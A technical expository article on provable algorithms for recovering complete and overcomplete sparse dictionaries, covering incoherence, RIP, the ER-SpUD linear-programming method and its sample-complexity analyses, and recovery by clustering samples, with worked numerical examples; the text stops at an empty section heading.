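# Provable algorithms for recovering overcomplete sparse dictionaries

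## The recovery problem and the terms of a guarantee

Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, is the problem of finding a set of building blocks that can express each data vector as a combination of only a few of them. When the data are small patches of photographs, the learned blocks resemble edges at various positions and angles. Engineers use learned blocks to denoise and sharpen images, neuroscientists have used them to model the visual cortex, and AI researchers now use a closely related method to look for meaningful directions inside language models.

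In the standard model, each sample is a vector y = Ax of n numbers. The dictionary A is an unknown n × m matrix whose columns a₁, …, aₘ have length one, and the code x has m entries, of which at most k are nonzero. Setting p samples side by side gives Y = AX, where Y is n × p and X is m × p. The goal is to recover A from Y alone. The dictionary is complete when m = n and A is invertible, and overcomplete when m > n. Most of the difficulty in the overcomplete case arises because the columns cannot all be perpendicular, or even linearly independent.

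### A dictionary with three columns

Recovery can be done by hand in a small example. Suppose n = 2 and m = 3, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let every code have a single nonzero entry. The samples might be (2, 0), (3, 4), (0, −1), (−1.2, −1.6), (0, 7) and (−3, 0). Each sample lies on one of three lines through the origin, and dividing it by its length gives a₁, a₂ or a₃, up to sign. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is a₃.

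Even here the answer is not quite unique. The sample (3, 4) is 5 times (0.6, 0.8), but it is also 10 times (0.3, 0.4) and −5 times (−0.6, −0.8). Requiring columns to have length one fixes the scale but not the sign. The order of the columns a₁ and a₂ is also arbitrary. In general, for any reordering Π of the columns and any diagonal matrix Λ without zeros on its diagonal, Y = (AΠΛ)(Λ⁻¹ΠᵀX), and the new codes are exactly as sparse as the old ones, so no number of samples can determine order, sign or scale. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012), which also gave the first polynomial-time recovery theorem, proved that these are the only ambiguities for square dictionaries under a random model of the codes. On the order of n log n samples are enough to rule out any other factorization with equally sparse rows of X.

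Now suppose the codes have two nonzero entries. The samples then fill the plane, and any three columns, no two of them parallel, can represent every sample with two nonzeros. Only the sparsity of the codes can identify A, and here they are not sparse enough, so no algorithm can recover A, whatever its running time.

Exact recovery is often too strong a requirement, so theorems include an error measure. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, define two dictionaries as column-wise ε-close if, after some reordering and sign flips of the columns, every column of one is within distance ε of the matching column in the other. An estimate of (0.8, 0.6) for a₃ would be off by about 0.28. This is a worst-case measure, so a single inaccurate column is enough to violate it. Each sample combines k columns, whose errors can add up, and Arora,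 Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, put the accuracy that most applications need at about ε = 1/k. A guarantee for a fixed ε such as 0.1 is therefore much weaker than one in which ε shrinks as the problem grows.

### What the codes must look like

Sparsity alone does not make a dictionary recoverable. If a₁ and a₂ always occur together with equal coefficients, a single column along a₁ + a₂ can replace both and make the codes sparser, and the two original columns cannot be identified from the data. The codes must therefore be varied enough to distinguish the columns, and nearly all the theorems ensure this by assuming that the codes are drawn at random.

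The simplest choice is the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. Each entry of the code is independently nonzero with probability θ, called the relative sparsity, so a code of length m has about k = θm nonzeros. Each nonzero value is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The model makes calculation easy, but it is a strong assumption that each column appears independently of the others. Arora, Ge and Moitra relax this by letting the positions of the nonzeros depend on each other to a limited extent. The probability that a given group of ℓ entries is all nonzero may exceed its value under independence by a factor of at most c^ℓ, for a constant c. Their nonzero entries have mean zero and absolute value between 1 and a constant C, which rules out coefficients too small to detect.

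### Incoherence

The other half of the assumptions concerns A. Telling two nearly identical columns apart takes very good data, so the simplest condition keeps every pair well separated. A is μ-incoherent if every two distinct columns have an inner product of absolute value at most μ/√n. For unit vectors, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy dictionary, the largest inner product is 0.8, between a₂ and a₃, so μ = 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13.

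The factor √n is there because the largest inner product between columns of a substantially overcomplete dictionary cannot be much smaller than 1/√n. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) cites a lower bound of √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) on this inner product. The paper calls the inner product itself μ(A), which is μ/√n in the present notation. For three columns in the plane the bound equals 1/2, which three lines 60 degrees apart attain. For m = 2n it is about 0.7/√n, and for much wider dictionaries it approaches 1/√n. Placing the n coordinate vectors next to the n columns of a Fourier matrix gives 2n columns with μ = 1, close to the lower bound of about 0.7 for that width.

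Random columns also come close to it, even when there are enormously many of them. The inner product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions is a sum of n terms of size about 1/n with random signs, so it is typically about 1/√n in size. By a standard bound, it exceeds μ/√n in size with probability at most 2e^(−μ²/2). A dictionary has fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ/√n is at most m²e^(−μ²/2), which is small once μ is somewhat larger than 2√(ln m). This threshold grows only as the square root of ln m, which is why Arora, Ge and Moitra, who count a dictionary as incoherent when μ grows no faster than log n, can remark that a random one qualifies even for m = n¹⁰⁰.

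That remark applies to very large n. At n = 10,000, the same formula with m = n¹⁰⁰ gives μ of about 61 and inner products of up to 0.61, which is too large to call the dictionary incoherent. With m = 100,000 columns, μ is about 7 and the inner products stay below 0.08.

### Finding the codes when the dictionary is known

Sparse recovery is the easier problem of finding x when A is known. It is the baseline for what follows, since one can hardly expect to learn a dictionary from codes that could not be recovered even if the dictionary were known.

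When A is overcomplete, Ax = y has infinitely many solutions x for each y, and we naturally want the one with the fewest nonzeros. Finding it is NP-hard in general. The usual substitute is to minimize the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, subject to Ax = y. This is a linear program that ordinary software can solve. In the toy dictionary, y = (3, 4) can be written as 5a₃, with ℓ1 norm 5, or as 3a₁ + 4a₂, with ℓ1 norm 7, so ℓ1 minimization returns the sparse code. As expected, it fails to recover the code a₁ + a₂ from y = (1, 1). That code has norm 2, while the minimizer, 0.25a₁ + 1.25a₃, has norm 1.5.

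*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended the first guarantees for this method from pairs of bases to general dictionaries. It proved that ℓ1 minimization finds x exactly, and that x is the unique sparsest solution, whenever k < ½(1 + √n/μ). For the proof, let M = μ/√n and suppose x + e is another solution, so that Ae = 0. Taking the inner product of Ae with the column aⱼ gives eⱼ = −Σ⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩eᵢ, where the sum is over all i other than j. Hence |eⱼ| is at most M times the sum of the other |eᵢ|, and no single entry can hold more than a share M/(1 + M) of the ℓ1 norm of e. But if the ℓ1 norm of x + e is no larger than that of x, the k positions where x is nonzero must hold at least half the norm of e, because e can only increase the norm at the other positions. So k·M/(1 + M) must be at least ½, which is impossible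 when k is below the limit. In the toy case M = 0.8, the limit is 1.125, so recovery is guaranteed when x has one nonzero entry. The solutions of Ae = 0 are the multiples of (3, 4, −5), whose largest entry holds 5/12 of the norm, just under half.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove the same limit for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one column at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error. Since μ cannot be much smaller than 1, both guarantees hold only for k up to order √n. Arora, Ge and Moitra quote the condition as k ≤ √n/(2μ).

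Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random 100 × 200 dictionary with a largest inner product of 0.424, for which the theorem guarantees recovery only at k = 1. In their simulations with random codes, both methods recovered the code for every k up to 26. The gap arises because the theorem must hold for the worst code in the worst dictionary with the given μ, and random instances are far from that.

A finer condition closes most of the gap. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the constant δₖ of a dictionary as the smallest number for which

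(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

holds for every vector c with at most k nonzeros. A dictionary with small δₖ has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at level k: it nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different k-sparse codes can never give the same sample, because their difference has at most 2k nonzeros and A cannot send it to zero. Under a somewhat stricter condition, for which δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < ¼ suffices, ℓ1 minimization finds the code.

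Incoherence implies RIP for small k, since δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ/√n, but this bound becomes useless when k is near √n/μ. It comes from treating all k² inner products as having the worst size and sign, whereas in a random matrix most of them cancel. Random Gaussian dictionaries therefore satisfy RIP for k up to a constant times n/log(m/n), which is nearly linear in n. However, RIP is harder to check for a given matrix than μ is to compute, because μ takes about m²/2 inner products, while the definition of δₖ involves every set of k columns. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, still develops recovery under coherence and recovery under RIP as separate theories.

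The constants in the early RIP proofs were poor. For m = 2n, Candes and Tao could prove recovery only for k up to 0.00023m. They thought this bound was overly pessimistic, and in their experiments recovery worked for k up to about 0.17m. Later work located the exact boundary between success and failure for large random problems. When m is much larger than n, ℓ1 minimization goes from almost certain success to almost certain failure as k passes n/(2 ln(m/n)).

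With n = 10,000 and m = 100,000 random columns, the incoherence limit √n/(2μ) allows k of about 7, while the boundary for random problems is at k of about 2,000. An algorithm that learns an unknown dictionary A with k near √n matches the incoherence guarantee for a known A, and one that reaches k nearly linear in n matches the RIP guarantee.

### Neither factor is known

If the codes are known, least squares gives the dictionary, and if the dictionary is known, ℓ1 minimization gives the codes. In dictionary learning, both are unknown. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed finding the dictionary A and the codes X together by minimizing the sum over all samples of ‖y − Ax‖² plus a penalty that grows as x becomes less sparse. This objective is not convex, so gradient descent on it may stop in the wrong place. The pairs (A, X) and (−A, −X) do equally well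 on it, and if it were convex, their midpoint would do at least as well. But the midpoint is (0, 0), which reconstructs none of the data.

Practitioners nonetheless used alternating minimization, which starts with a guess for A, computes codes for that guess, uses those codes to improve A, and repeats. Olshausen and Field updated A with gradient steps and found that, on image patches, its columns came to resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. The method of optimal directions (MOD), from 1999, replaces the gradient step with a full least-squares solution for A. K-SVD, from 2006, updates one column at a time. It gathers the samples whose codes use that column, subtracts the other columns' contributions, and replaces the column with the direction that best fits the remainder, found by a singular value decomposition.

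Arora and colleagues observed in 2015 that practitioners regarded sparse coding as solved, and that these simple heuristics far outperformed the provable algorithms of the day in speed, amount of data needed and quality of results. But the heuristics lacked a proof of correctness. When the first guess is far from A, the codes computed from it can be badly wrong, and those errors carry over into the next dictionary. The iteration may also settle on a dictionary with nearly parallel columns, which makes sparse recovery fail.

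A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a newer heuristic for the same problem. It is a neural network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input while only a few hidden units are active. For language models, the input y is an activation vector, the list of n numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The encoder multiplies y by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives m hidden values. The decoder multiplies those values by a second n × m matrix and usually adds another offset to produce the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction error by gradient descent, and either an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden values or a rule that keeps only the largest few makes them sparse. The decoder's columns serve as the dictionary, the hidden values as the code, and L0, the average number of hidden units active on a sample, corresponds to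 k. An SAE computes each code with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which takes much less computation than solving a sparse recovery problem for every sample, as K-SVD does, but restricts the codes that the method can find.

### Reading a theorem

Recovery theorems differ in ways that their abstracts tend to compress, and five items pin one down.

1. The condition on A. It may be invertibility, incoherence, RIP or a bound on how far A can stretch a vector. A theorem for random dictionaries covers less than a theorem for every incoherent one.
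2. The distribution of the codes. The points to check are whether the nonzeros occur independently, whether their values are symmetric around zero, and whether they may be arbitrarily small.
3. The largest k, to set against √n and n. Some papers state θ instead, and a constant θ means a k proportional to m.
4. The number of samples and the running time. Every column has to occur at least once, which for random codes already takes about (m/k) log m samples, and many algorithms need far more. A running time can be polynomial in n and still have an exponent that blows up as ε shrinks.
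5. The starting point. Some algorithms start from nothing. Others converge only from an estimate already close to A, and then a second algorithm has to supply that estimate under conditions of its own.

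## Square dictionaries recovered by linear programming

The recovery theorem of Spielman and colleagues covers every complete dictionary if the samples contain no noise. Their algorithm finds the rows of X one at a time, then computes A.

### The rows of X are the sparsest vectors available

Row i of X lists the coefficient of column aᵢ in each of the p samples, and about θp of these are nonzero. Since Y = AX, every row of Y is a linear combination of the rows of X. When A is invertible, X = A⁻¹Y, so each row of X equals wᵀY for some weight vector w. X and Y therefore have the same row space.

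Sparsity distinguishes the rows of X from everything else in that space. Two rows seldom have nonzeros in the same places, so a combination of both is nonzero on about (2θ − θ²)p samples, nearly twice as many as either row alone. Spielman and colleagues proved that if p exceeds a constant times n log n and θ is below some constant, then with high probability every row of X has at most (10/9)θp nonzeros and every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)θp.

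The difficulty in the proof is that several rows may be nonzero on the same sample and cancel each other out. The nonzero values are symmetric around zero, so their signs behave like coin flips, and by a lemma of Erdős a fixed weighted sum of two or more random signs is zero with probability at most ½. So, except with tiny probability, the combination of rows is nonzero on at least a fifth of the samples where any of those rows is nonzero. For 17 or more rows, that fifth exceeds (11/9)θp. For fewer rows and small θ, most of these samples involve only one of the rows, so no cancellation can occur on them.

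The rows of X are, up to scale, the n sparsest directions in the row space of Y. The rows of any other factorization would have to lie in the same space, so if they were equally sparse, they could only be multiples of the rows of X. Earlier uniqueness arguments required k + 1 samples from each possible set of k columns. With n = 100 and k = 5, that is about 450 million samples, while n ln n is about 460. When θ is near 1/n, recovery needs at least order n log n samples, since every column has to occur at least once.

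### From counting nonzeros to a linear program

One could now look for the w ≠ 0 that gives wᵀY the fewest nonzeros. Neither the count nor the condition w ≠ 0 is convex, and finding the sparsest vector in a subspace is hard in general (its random version is known as the planted sparse vector problem). Spielman and colleagues replaced the count with the ℓ1 norm and excluded w = 0 with a single linear equation:

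minimize ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

This is a linear program for any fixed vector r. Whether it returns a row of X depends on r, and a change of variables makes the dependence visible. Let z = Aᵀw and b = A⁻¹r. Then wᵀY = wᵀAX = zᵀX and rᵀw = bᵀAᵀw = bᵀz, so the program is equivalent to

minimize ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1.

Nobody can solve this second version, because A and X are unknown, but its solutions correspond exactly to those of the first. The program recovers row j of X when the only nonzero entry of the optimal z is in position j.

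If ‖zᵀX‖₁ were exactly proportional to ‖z‖₁, the program would minimize ‖z‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1. Since bᵀz is at most ‖z‖₁ times the largest entry of b in absolute value, z would reach the minimum by putting all its weight on that entry. The program would then return the corresponding row of X.

This explains the choice of r. If r is a sample (a column of Y), then b is the corresponding column of X, which is sparse and has its largest entry in different places for different samples. An earlier algorithm by Gottlieb and Neylon used the coordinate vectors as r instead. If A is a Hadamard matrix, the entries of A⁻¹r then all have the same size, so none is largest, and the method provably fails.

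The algorithm, ER-SpUD (Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries), solves the linear program for many choices of r and collects the outputs. One version uses each column of Y as r, and the other pairs the columns at random and uses the sum of each pair. A greedy second stage goes through the outputs from sparsest to densest and keeps each one that is linearly independent of those already kept, until it has n. Wrong outputs are combinations of several rows of X and therefore denser than the true rows, so the greedy stage reaches the true rows first. The dictionary is then A = YYᵀ(XYᵀ)⁻¹.

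### A worked case with two rows

The ℓ1 norm of zᵀX is only roughly proportional to that of z, and so the largest entry of b has to be clearly larger than the second largest. Take n = 2, p = 10 and any invertible A, with

x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
x₂ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

as the rows of X. The first four samples contribute |z₁| each to the cost, and the last four contribute |z₂| each. The fifth and sixth, where the rows overlap, contribute |z₁ + z₂| + |z₁ − z₂|, which equals twice the larger of |z₁| and |z₂|. The total is 4|z₁| + 4|z₂| + 2 max(|z₁|, |z₂|).

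Let r be the fifth sample, so that b = (1, 1) and the constraint is z₁ + z₂ = 1. Either row alone gives an objective value of 6. The mixture z = (½, ½) gives 5, so the program returns (½, ½, ½, ½, 1, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½), which has nine nonzeros and is not a row of X.

Now let r be the sum of the first and fifth samples. Then b = (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and the constraint is 2z₁ + z₂ = 1. Row 1 alone, with z = (½, 0), has objective value 3, and the equal mixture z = (⅓, ⅓) has objective value 10/3. The program correctly returns x₁/2.

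In this example the linear program recovers row 1 whenever the second entry of b is less than ⅔ of the first. The threshold depends on how much the rows overlap, and it would rise to 0.98 if each row had 98 nonzeros of its own and the same two shared samples. Sparser codes overlap less, so a smaller gap between the two entries is enough.

### The guarantees and the √n barrier

The proof for large n has two steps. The first shows that the optimal z is zero wherever b is zero. If b has at most 1/(8θ) nonzeros, then fewer than a quarter of the samples involve any of the rows where b is nonzero. Weight on the other rows does not help satisfy the constraint. It could lower the objective only on those samples, and it raises the objective by more on the rest. The second step considers only the rows where b is nonzero. These are so few that most samples involve at most one of them, so the objective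 is nearly proportional to ‖z‖₁. The deviation from proportionality does not change the minimizer if the relative gap γ between the two largest entries of b exceeds about 8θ times the number of nonzeros in b.

A column of X has about θn nonzeros, so the condition is roughly that θ²n is at most a constant times γ. Among Gaussian values, the largest typically exceeds the second largest by a fraction of order 1/log n. This gives the theorem for single columns. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, with p above a constant times n² log² n and

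2/n ≤ θ ≤ α/√(n log n)

for a constant α, ER-SpUD finds all n rows of X with probability at least 1 − O(p⁻¹⁰).

Summing two columns widens the gap. If exactly one row is nonzero in both columns, its two entries have the same sign, and no other entry in either column is larger in magnitude than either of them, then the sum's largest entry is at least twice as large as any other. This makes γ at least ½ and removes the logarithm from the bound on θ, so the second theorem allows θ up to α/√n with the same order of samples. It also allows nonzero values from any symmetric distribution whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, including values of ±1, for which a single column has no gap.

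Both theorems thus stop at k of order √n, and Spielman and colleagues showed that a sharper proof could not move this limit by more than logarithmic factors. This follows from comparing two candidates for z. The first puts all its weight on the coordinate where b is largest. Each row of X has ℓ1 norm of order θp, and the largest entry of b is of order √(log n), so the objective value is of order θp/√(log n). The second spreads the weight evenly, with z = sign(b)/‖b‖₁, which also satisfies bᵀz = 1. A typical sample shares about θ²n nonzero positions with b, and their contributions have random signs, so their sum has magnitude about θ√n. Summing over p samples and dividing by ‖b‖₁, which is of order θn, gives an objective value of order p/√n.

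The spread-out candidate therefore has the lower objective value once θ exceeds a constant times √(log n / n). Above that threshold, a program with a single column as r has a vanishing probability of returning a row of X, and nearly the same proof covers sums of two columns. With n = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, the single-column guarantee holds up to k ≈ 33, the two-column guarantee holds up to k = 100, and failure becomes nearly certain at k ≈ 300.

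The barrier comes from this linear program rather than from the recovery problem, since the factorization remains unique for θ up to a constant. Later methods based on nonconvex optimization recover complete dictionaries when k is proportional to n.

### Simulations

Spielman and colleagues tested the method on random Gaussian dictionaries with n from 10 to 60, exactly k nonzeros per sample for k from 1 to 10, and p = 5n ln n samples. They averaged the error over ten trials after removing the ambiguities of order and scale. They compared the method with K-SVD, online dictionary learning (an alternating method that processes samples in a stream), Gottlieb and Neylon's method, and a Newton method for unmixing recorded signals. K-SVD and online learning each had five random restarts.

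ER-SpUD either solved a problem to high numerical accuracy or failed, with a sharp boundary between the two. K-SVD and online learning sometimes got stuck in local optima even on fairly sparse problems. The Newton method handled denser codes when n was small, but ER-SpUD was more precise as n grew. A variant of ER-SpUD that looks for each new row only in directions not yet covered did best, solving nearly every problem except those with n = 10 and k ≥ 6. The published theorems do not cover this variant.

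The experiments at n = 60 used about 1,230 samples, while n² ln² n is about 60,000. The proof seemed to require far more samples than necessary, and Spielman and colleagues conjectured that order n log n would suffice. The experiments are too small to show much about the √n barrier, since √60 is only 7.7 and constants matter at that size.

### Cutting the number of samples

Luh and Vu (2015), in *Dictionary Learning with Few Samples and Matrix Concentration*, traced the n² to the step in the original proof that requires ‖vᵀX‖₁ to be close to its average for every vector v at once. For a single v, the probability of a large deviation is about e^(−cp/n) for a constant c. The original proof covers all v by summing this probability over a fine grid of roughly e^(4n ln n) vectors, and the sum is small only if p exceeds a multiple of n² log n.

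But neighbouring vectors tend to fail on the same draws of X, so adding up their failure probabilities counts the same event many times. Luh and Vu grouped the grid into clusters and counted each cluster roughly once, which reduced the number of samples they concluded ER-SpUD needs to p of order n log⁴ n. They also gave a separate algorithm for the sparsest case, θ = c/n, that needs only order n log n samples.

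The conclusion about ER-SpUD does not hold. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, found two gaps in the argument. The proof uses the closeness property for exponentially many submatrices of X, but Luh and Vu had shown only that each failure probability tends to zero, without a rate. Even with a good rate, the same argument would need p of order n^(3/2) log n for the densest codes allowed.

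The second gap cannot be closed because it lies in the algorithm. ER-SpUD pairs the samples at random, but the two-column argument needs, for each row of X, a pair whose samples are both nonzero in that row. If the nonzero values are ±1 and there is no such overlap, all the nonzero entries of b have size 1, so the objective value for a single row is its number of nonzeros. The program then never returns the row of X with the most nonzeros, because a row with fewer has a lower objective value.

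The two samples in a random pair rarely both have a nonzero coefficient in a given row. With n = 10,000, k = 10 and p = 5n ln n (about 460,000), there are 230,000 pairs, and each has this overlap with probability θ² = 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is 0.23. Błasiok and Nelson proved that for codes with ±1 values and k of order log n, the original ER-SpUD fails with probability tending to 1 whenever p is between 2n and order n^(2−ε) log n, for any fixed ε in (0, 1].

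They fix this by using every pair of samples. The example has about 10¹¹ pairs, of which about 106,000 overlap in any given row. With this change, and a proof that checks only the sums that occur, p of order n log(n/δ) is enough for success with probability 1 − δ, for θ from order 1/n to order 1/√n. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (Adamczak, 2016) independently makes the same change and reaches order n log n by a simpler proof, though it still cites Luh and Vu's result as established.

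So the conjecture is true if it means that some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with order n log n samples, but false for the algorithm as first published, at least when the nonzeros are ±1. For Gaussian values, Błasiok and Nelson thought that Luh and Vu's bound could be repaired, but they did not prove it. Using fewer samples also requires more computation. In the example, the number of linear programs rises from 230,000 to about 10¹¹, each with 10,000 variables. Neither paper gets past the √n barrier.

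### What goes wrong when m exceeds n

Luh and Vu extended their analysis to rectangular dictionaries with fewer columns than rows. The method fails for overcomplete dictionaries because its first step requires the rows of X to lie in the row space of Y, which is no longer true.

For any dictionary A, wᵀY = zᵀX, where z = Aᵀw. Obtaining row j of X requires z to be zero in every position except j, so w must be perpendicular to every column of A except aⱼ. When A is square and invertible, exactly one direction is perpendicular to the other n − 1 columns, and it is given by row j of A⁻¹. When m > n, there are at least n other columns, which in a typical dictionary span the whole space, so only w = 0 is perpendicular to all of them.

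The toy dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows this in two dimensions. For w = (w₁, w₂), z = (w₁, w₂, 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂), and at most one of these entries can be zero unless w = 0. The sparsest vectors in the row space of Y are therefore mixtures of two rows of X, such as x₁ + 0.6x₃. The uniqueness proof also fails here, because X has more rows than the row space of Y has dimensions.

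Vectors in the row space of Y combine more rows of X as m grows. If every n columns of A are linearly independent, a nonzero w can be perpendicular to at most n − 1 columns, so z = Aᵀw has at least m − n + 1 nonzeros. With n = 10,000 and m = 100,000, every nonzero vector in the row space combines at least 90,001 rows of X. If each sample has k = 20 nonzeros, about 18 of them on average fall among those rows, so the combination is nonzero on practically every sample. The row space therefore contains no sparse vector for a linear program to find.

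## Overcomplete dictionaries recovered by clustering samples

When m exceeds n, no combination of the rows of Y isolates a row of X, so the columns of Y, which are the samples, are more helpful. Two samples that use the same dictionary column tend to have a large inner product, so one can work out which samples share a column before knowing any column. Arora and colleagues used this observation to build a polynomial-time algorithm in their 2014 paper on incoherent dictionaries, and another group independently found a similar one at about the same time. Both algorithms collect the samples that contain a given column and then recover the column from them.

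### Comparing two samples

Call the set of positions where a code is nonzero its support. For samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′,

⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ xᵢx′ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where i runs over the support of x and j over the support of x′. Suppose first that all nonzeros are ±1. If the supports are disjoint, each of the k² terms involves two different columns, so its size is at most μ/√n. If the supports have exactly one column in common, the sum also contains one term of size 1, because a column's inner product with itself is 1. The test therefore declares a shared column whenever |⟨y, y′⟩| exceeds ½.

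The test works as long as the unwanted terms add up to less than ½. In the worst case they all have the same sign and total k²μ/√n, which is below ½ only for k up to about n^(1/4). But if the nonzeros have random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is at most kμ/√n. The Hanson-Wright inequality bounds the probability that a sum of products of independent random variables is far from its mean. It implies that samples with disjoint supports have an inner product below ½ with high probability if k is at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n).

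The test can still miss a shared column, because if two samples have two columns in common, the matching terms may be +1 and −1 and cancel. Moitra's *Algorithms for Dictionary Learning* therefore takes a large inner product to mean that the samples share a column, and a small one to mean that they might. Arora and Simchowitz (2015) point out in *Detecting overlapping communities, and theoretical frameworks for learning deep nets and dictionaries* that the matching terms cannot cancel when all coefficients are positive. However, the unwanted terms then lose their random signs too, and the paper's argument for that case needs k below about n^(1/4).

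### Where the test starts to fail

Suppose n = 10,000, m = 100,000, the nonzero coefficients are ±1, and every two columns have an inner product of size 0.01, which is typical for random columns and gives μ = 1. The unwanted sum then has a standard deviation of 0.01k, and a normal distribution gives a fair estimate of how often it exceeds ½.

| k | Standard deviation of the unwanted sum | Chance that a pair with disjoint supports passes | Chance that two random samples share a column |
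|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00006% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 32% | 2.5% |

At k = 7 a false positive is impossible, since 49 terms of size 0.01 cannot add up to ½. At k = 10 there is about one false positive for every 1,700 true ones. The test starts to fail around k = 15, with four false positives for every ten true ones, and at k = 20 there are three false positives for every true one. Two samples with one common column still pass more than 99% of the time at k = 20, but so few pairs share a column that even a 1% error rate among the others produces more false positives than true ones.

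The theorem's limit on k is stricter than the table suggests is necessary, because the proof allows no false positives across all pairs of samples and uses the largest inner product rather than the typical one. A random dictionary of this size has μ of about 7, so with the constant set to 1, the limit √n/(μ log n) is about 1.6. The theorem therefore covers only k = 1, although the test works well at k = 10.

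### Clusters that overlap

The algorithm builds a graph whose nodes are the samples and connects two samples whenever they pass the test. The samples that contain column aᵢ form a cluster Cᵢ with about pk/m members, most of them connected to each other. Standard methods would find these clusters easily if they did not overlap, but each sample belongs to k clusters, one for each nonzero in its code. Its neighbours are therefore a mixture of k groups that may have nothing else in common.

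The difficulty is that a triangle in the graph is not enough to determine whether its three samples share a column. Samples with supports {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} form a triangle and share column 1. Samples with supports {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} also form a triangle, but no column belongs to all three.

A new sample connects to all three samples of the first kind if it uses column 1, which happens with probability about k/m. To connect to all three samples of the second kind through columns 1, 2 and 3, it must use at least two of them, which happens with probability about 3(k/m)². Counting the common neighbours of the three samples therefore shows whether they share a column.

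Arora and colleagues prove this for general supports. If three samples share a column, a new sample connects to all of them with probability at least k/(2m), because it contains the shared column with probability about k/m and then seldom contains any of their other columns. If they share none, the probability is at most

k⁶/m³ + 3k³t/m²,

where t is the total number of columns that the three pairs have in common. The first term covers a new sample that meets each support in a different place, since it meets any one support with probability at most about k²/m. The second covers a new sample that contains a column common to two of the supports and another column from the third. Both terms are much smaller than k/m when k is well below m^(2/5) and t is small.

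With m = 100,000, k = 10 and p = 1 billion samples, three samples with a common column have at least 50,000 common neighbours on average. Three samples that share columns only in pairs, as in the triangle, have at most about 900. The algorithm sets its threshold at pk/(10m), which is 10,000 here.

The clustering then takes three steps.

1. Pick a random edge, joining samples u and v.
2. Collect every sample w for which u, v and w have at least pk/(10m) common neighbours. If u and v share exactly one column, the collected set is that column's cluster. If they share two, it is the union of two clusters.
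3. Repeat this about m log² m times, so that every column turns up as the only one shared by some pair. Then delete each set whose u and v also lie together in a strictly smaller set, which removes the unions.

This leaves one cluster per column, found without an estimate of any column. The method depends on the random placement of the nonzeros. Arora and Simchowitz know of no algorithm that recovers the groups when the graph is a union of arbitrary, fully connected groups. Earlier algorithms for overlapping communities in social networks would take time quasi-polynomial in k.

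Replacing triples with groups of ℓ samples allows denser codes. A new sample connects to all ℓ of them by separate coincidences with probability about (k²/m)^ℓ, and through one shared column with probability near k/m. This separates the two cases for k up to a constant times m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)). The bound is m^(2/5) for ℓ = 3 and about m^0.47 for ℓ = 10, and it approaches √m as ℓ grows. The proof must also handle a new sample that reaches all ℓ supports with fewer than ℓ columns. This is rare because one of its columns must lie in two supports at once, and two random supports have only a few columns in common.

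Larger groups take more computation, since the number of repetitions grows by a factor of k each time ℓ increases by one. They are also often unnecessary, because once m exceeds n^(5/4), m^(2/5) is larger than √n and incoherence sets the limit on k. For n = 10,000, this threshold is m = 100,000.

### Reading a column from its cluster

Every sample in Cᵢ contains some multiple of aᵢ, but the coefficients are negative as often as positive, so the average of the cluster is close to zero. The algorithm therefore sorts the samples by sign before averaging. If two samples in Cᵢ share only aᵢ, their inner product is positive when their coefficients on aᵢ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The algorithm picks one sample and compares the others with it, directly or through a third sample. Such a third sample always exists, because any given sample can be compared directly with at least two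 thirds of the cluster.

The average of the larger half then points along aᵢ, because the other columns appear with random signs and cancel. The other columns in each sample have total squared length about k, so estimating aᵢ to within error ε requires about k log m/ε² samples in the cluster. Only a fraction k/m of the samples lie in a given cluster, so the total number needed is about m log m/ε².

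An alternative skips the sorting by sign and takes the top singular vector, the direction in which the cluster's samples vary the most. All the samples in Cᵢ have a component along aᵢ, while any other column appears in only about a fraction k/m of them. K-SVD finds its columns in a similar way, but it groups samples using its current estimate of the dictionary. Arora and colleagues regard their analysis as a partial explanation of why K-SVD works.

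The singular vector also works when the coefficients have nonzero mean, but its guaranteed error is of order μk/√n or √(k/m), whichever is larger, and more samples do not reduce it. In the running example with k = 10, this error is about 0.1. For coefficients with mean zero, Arora and Simchowitz obtain a much smaller error, of order k/n, if A stretches no vector by more than a constant times √(m/n). This condition implies that the columns of A spread fairly evenly over all directions.

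### Refining the estimate

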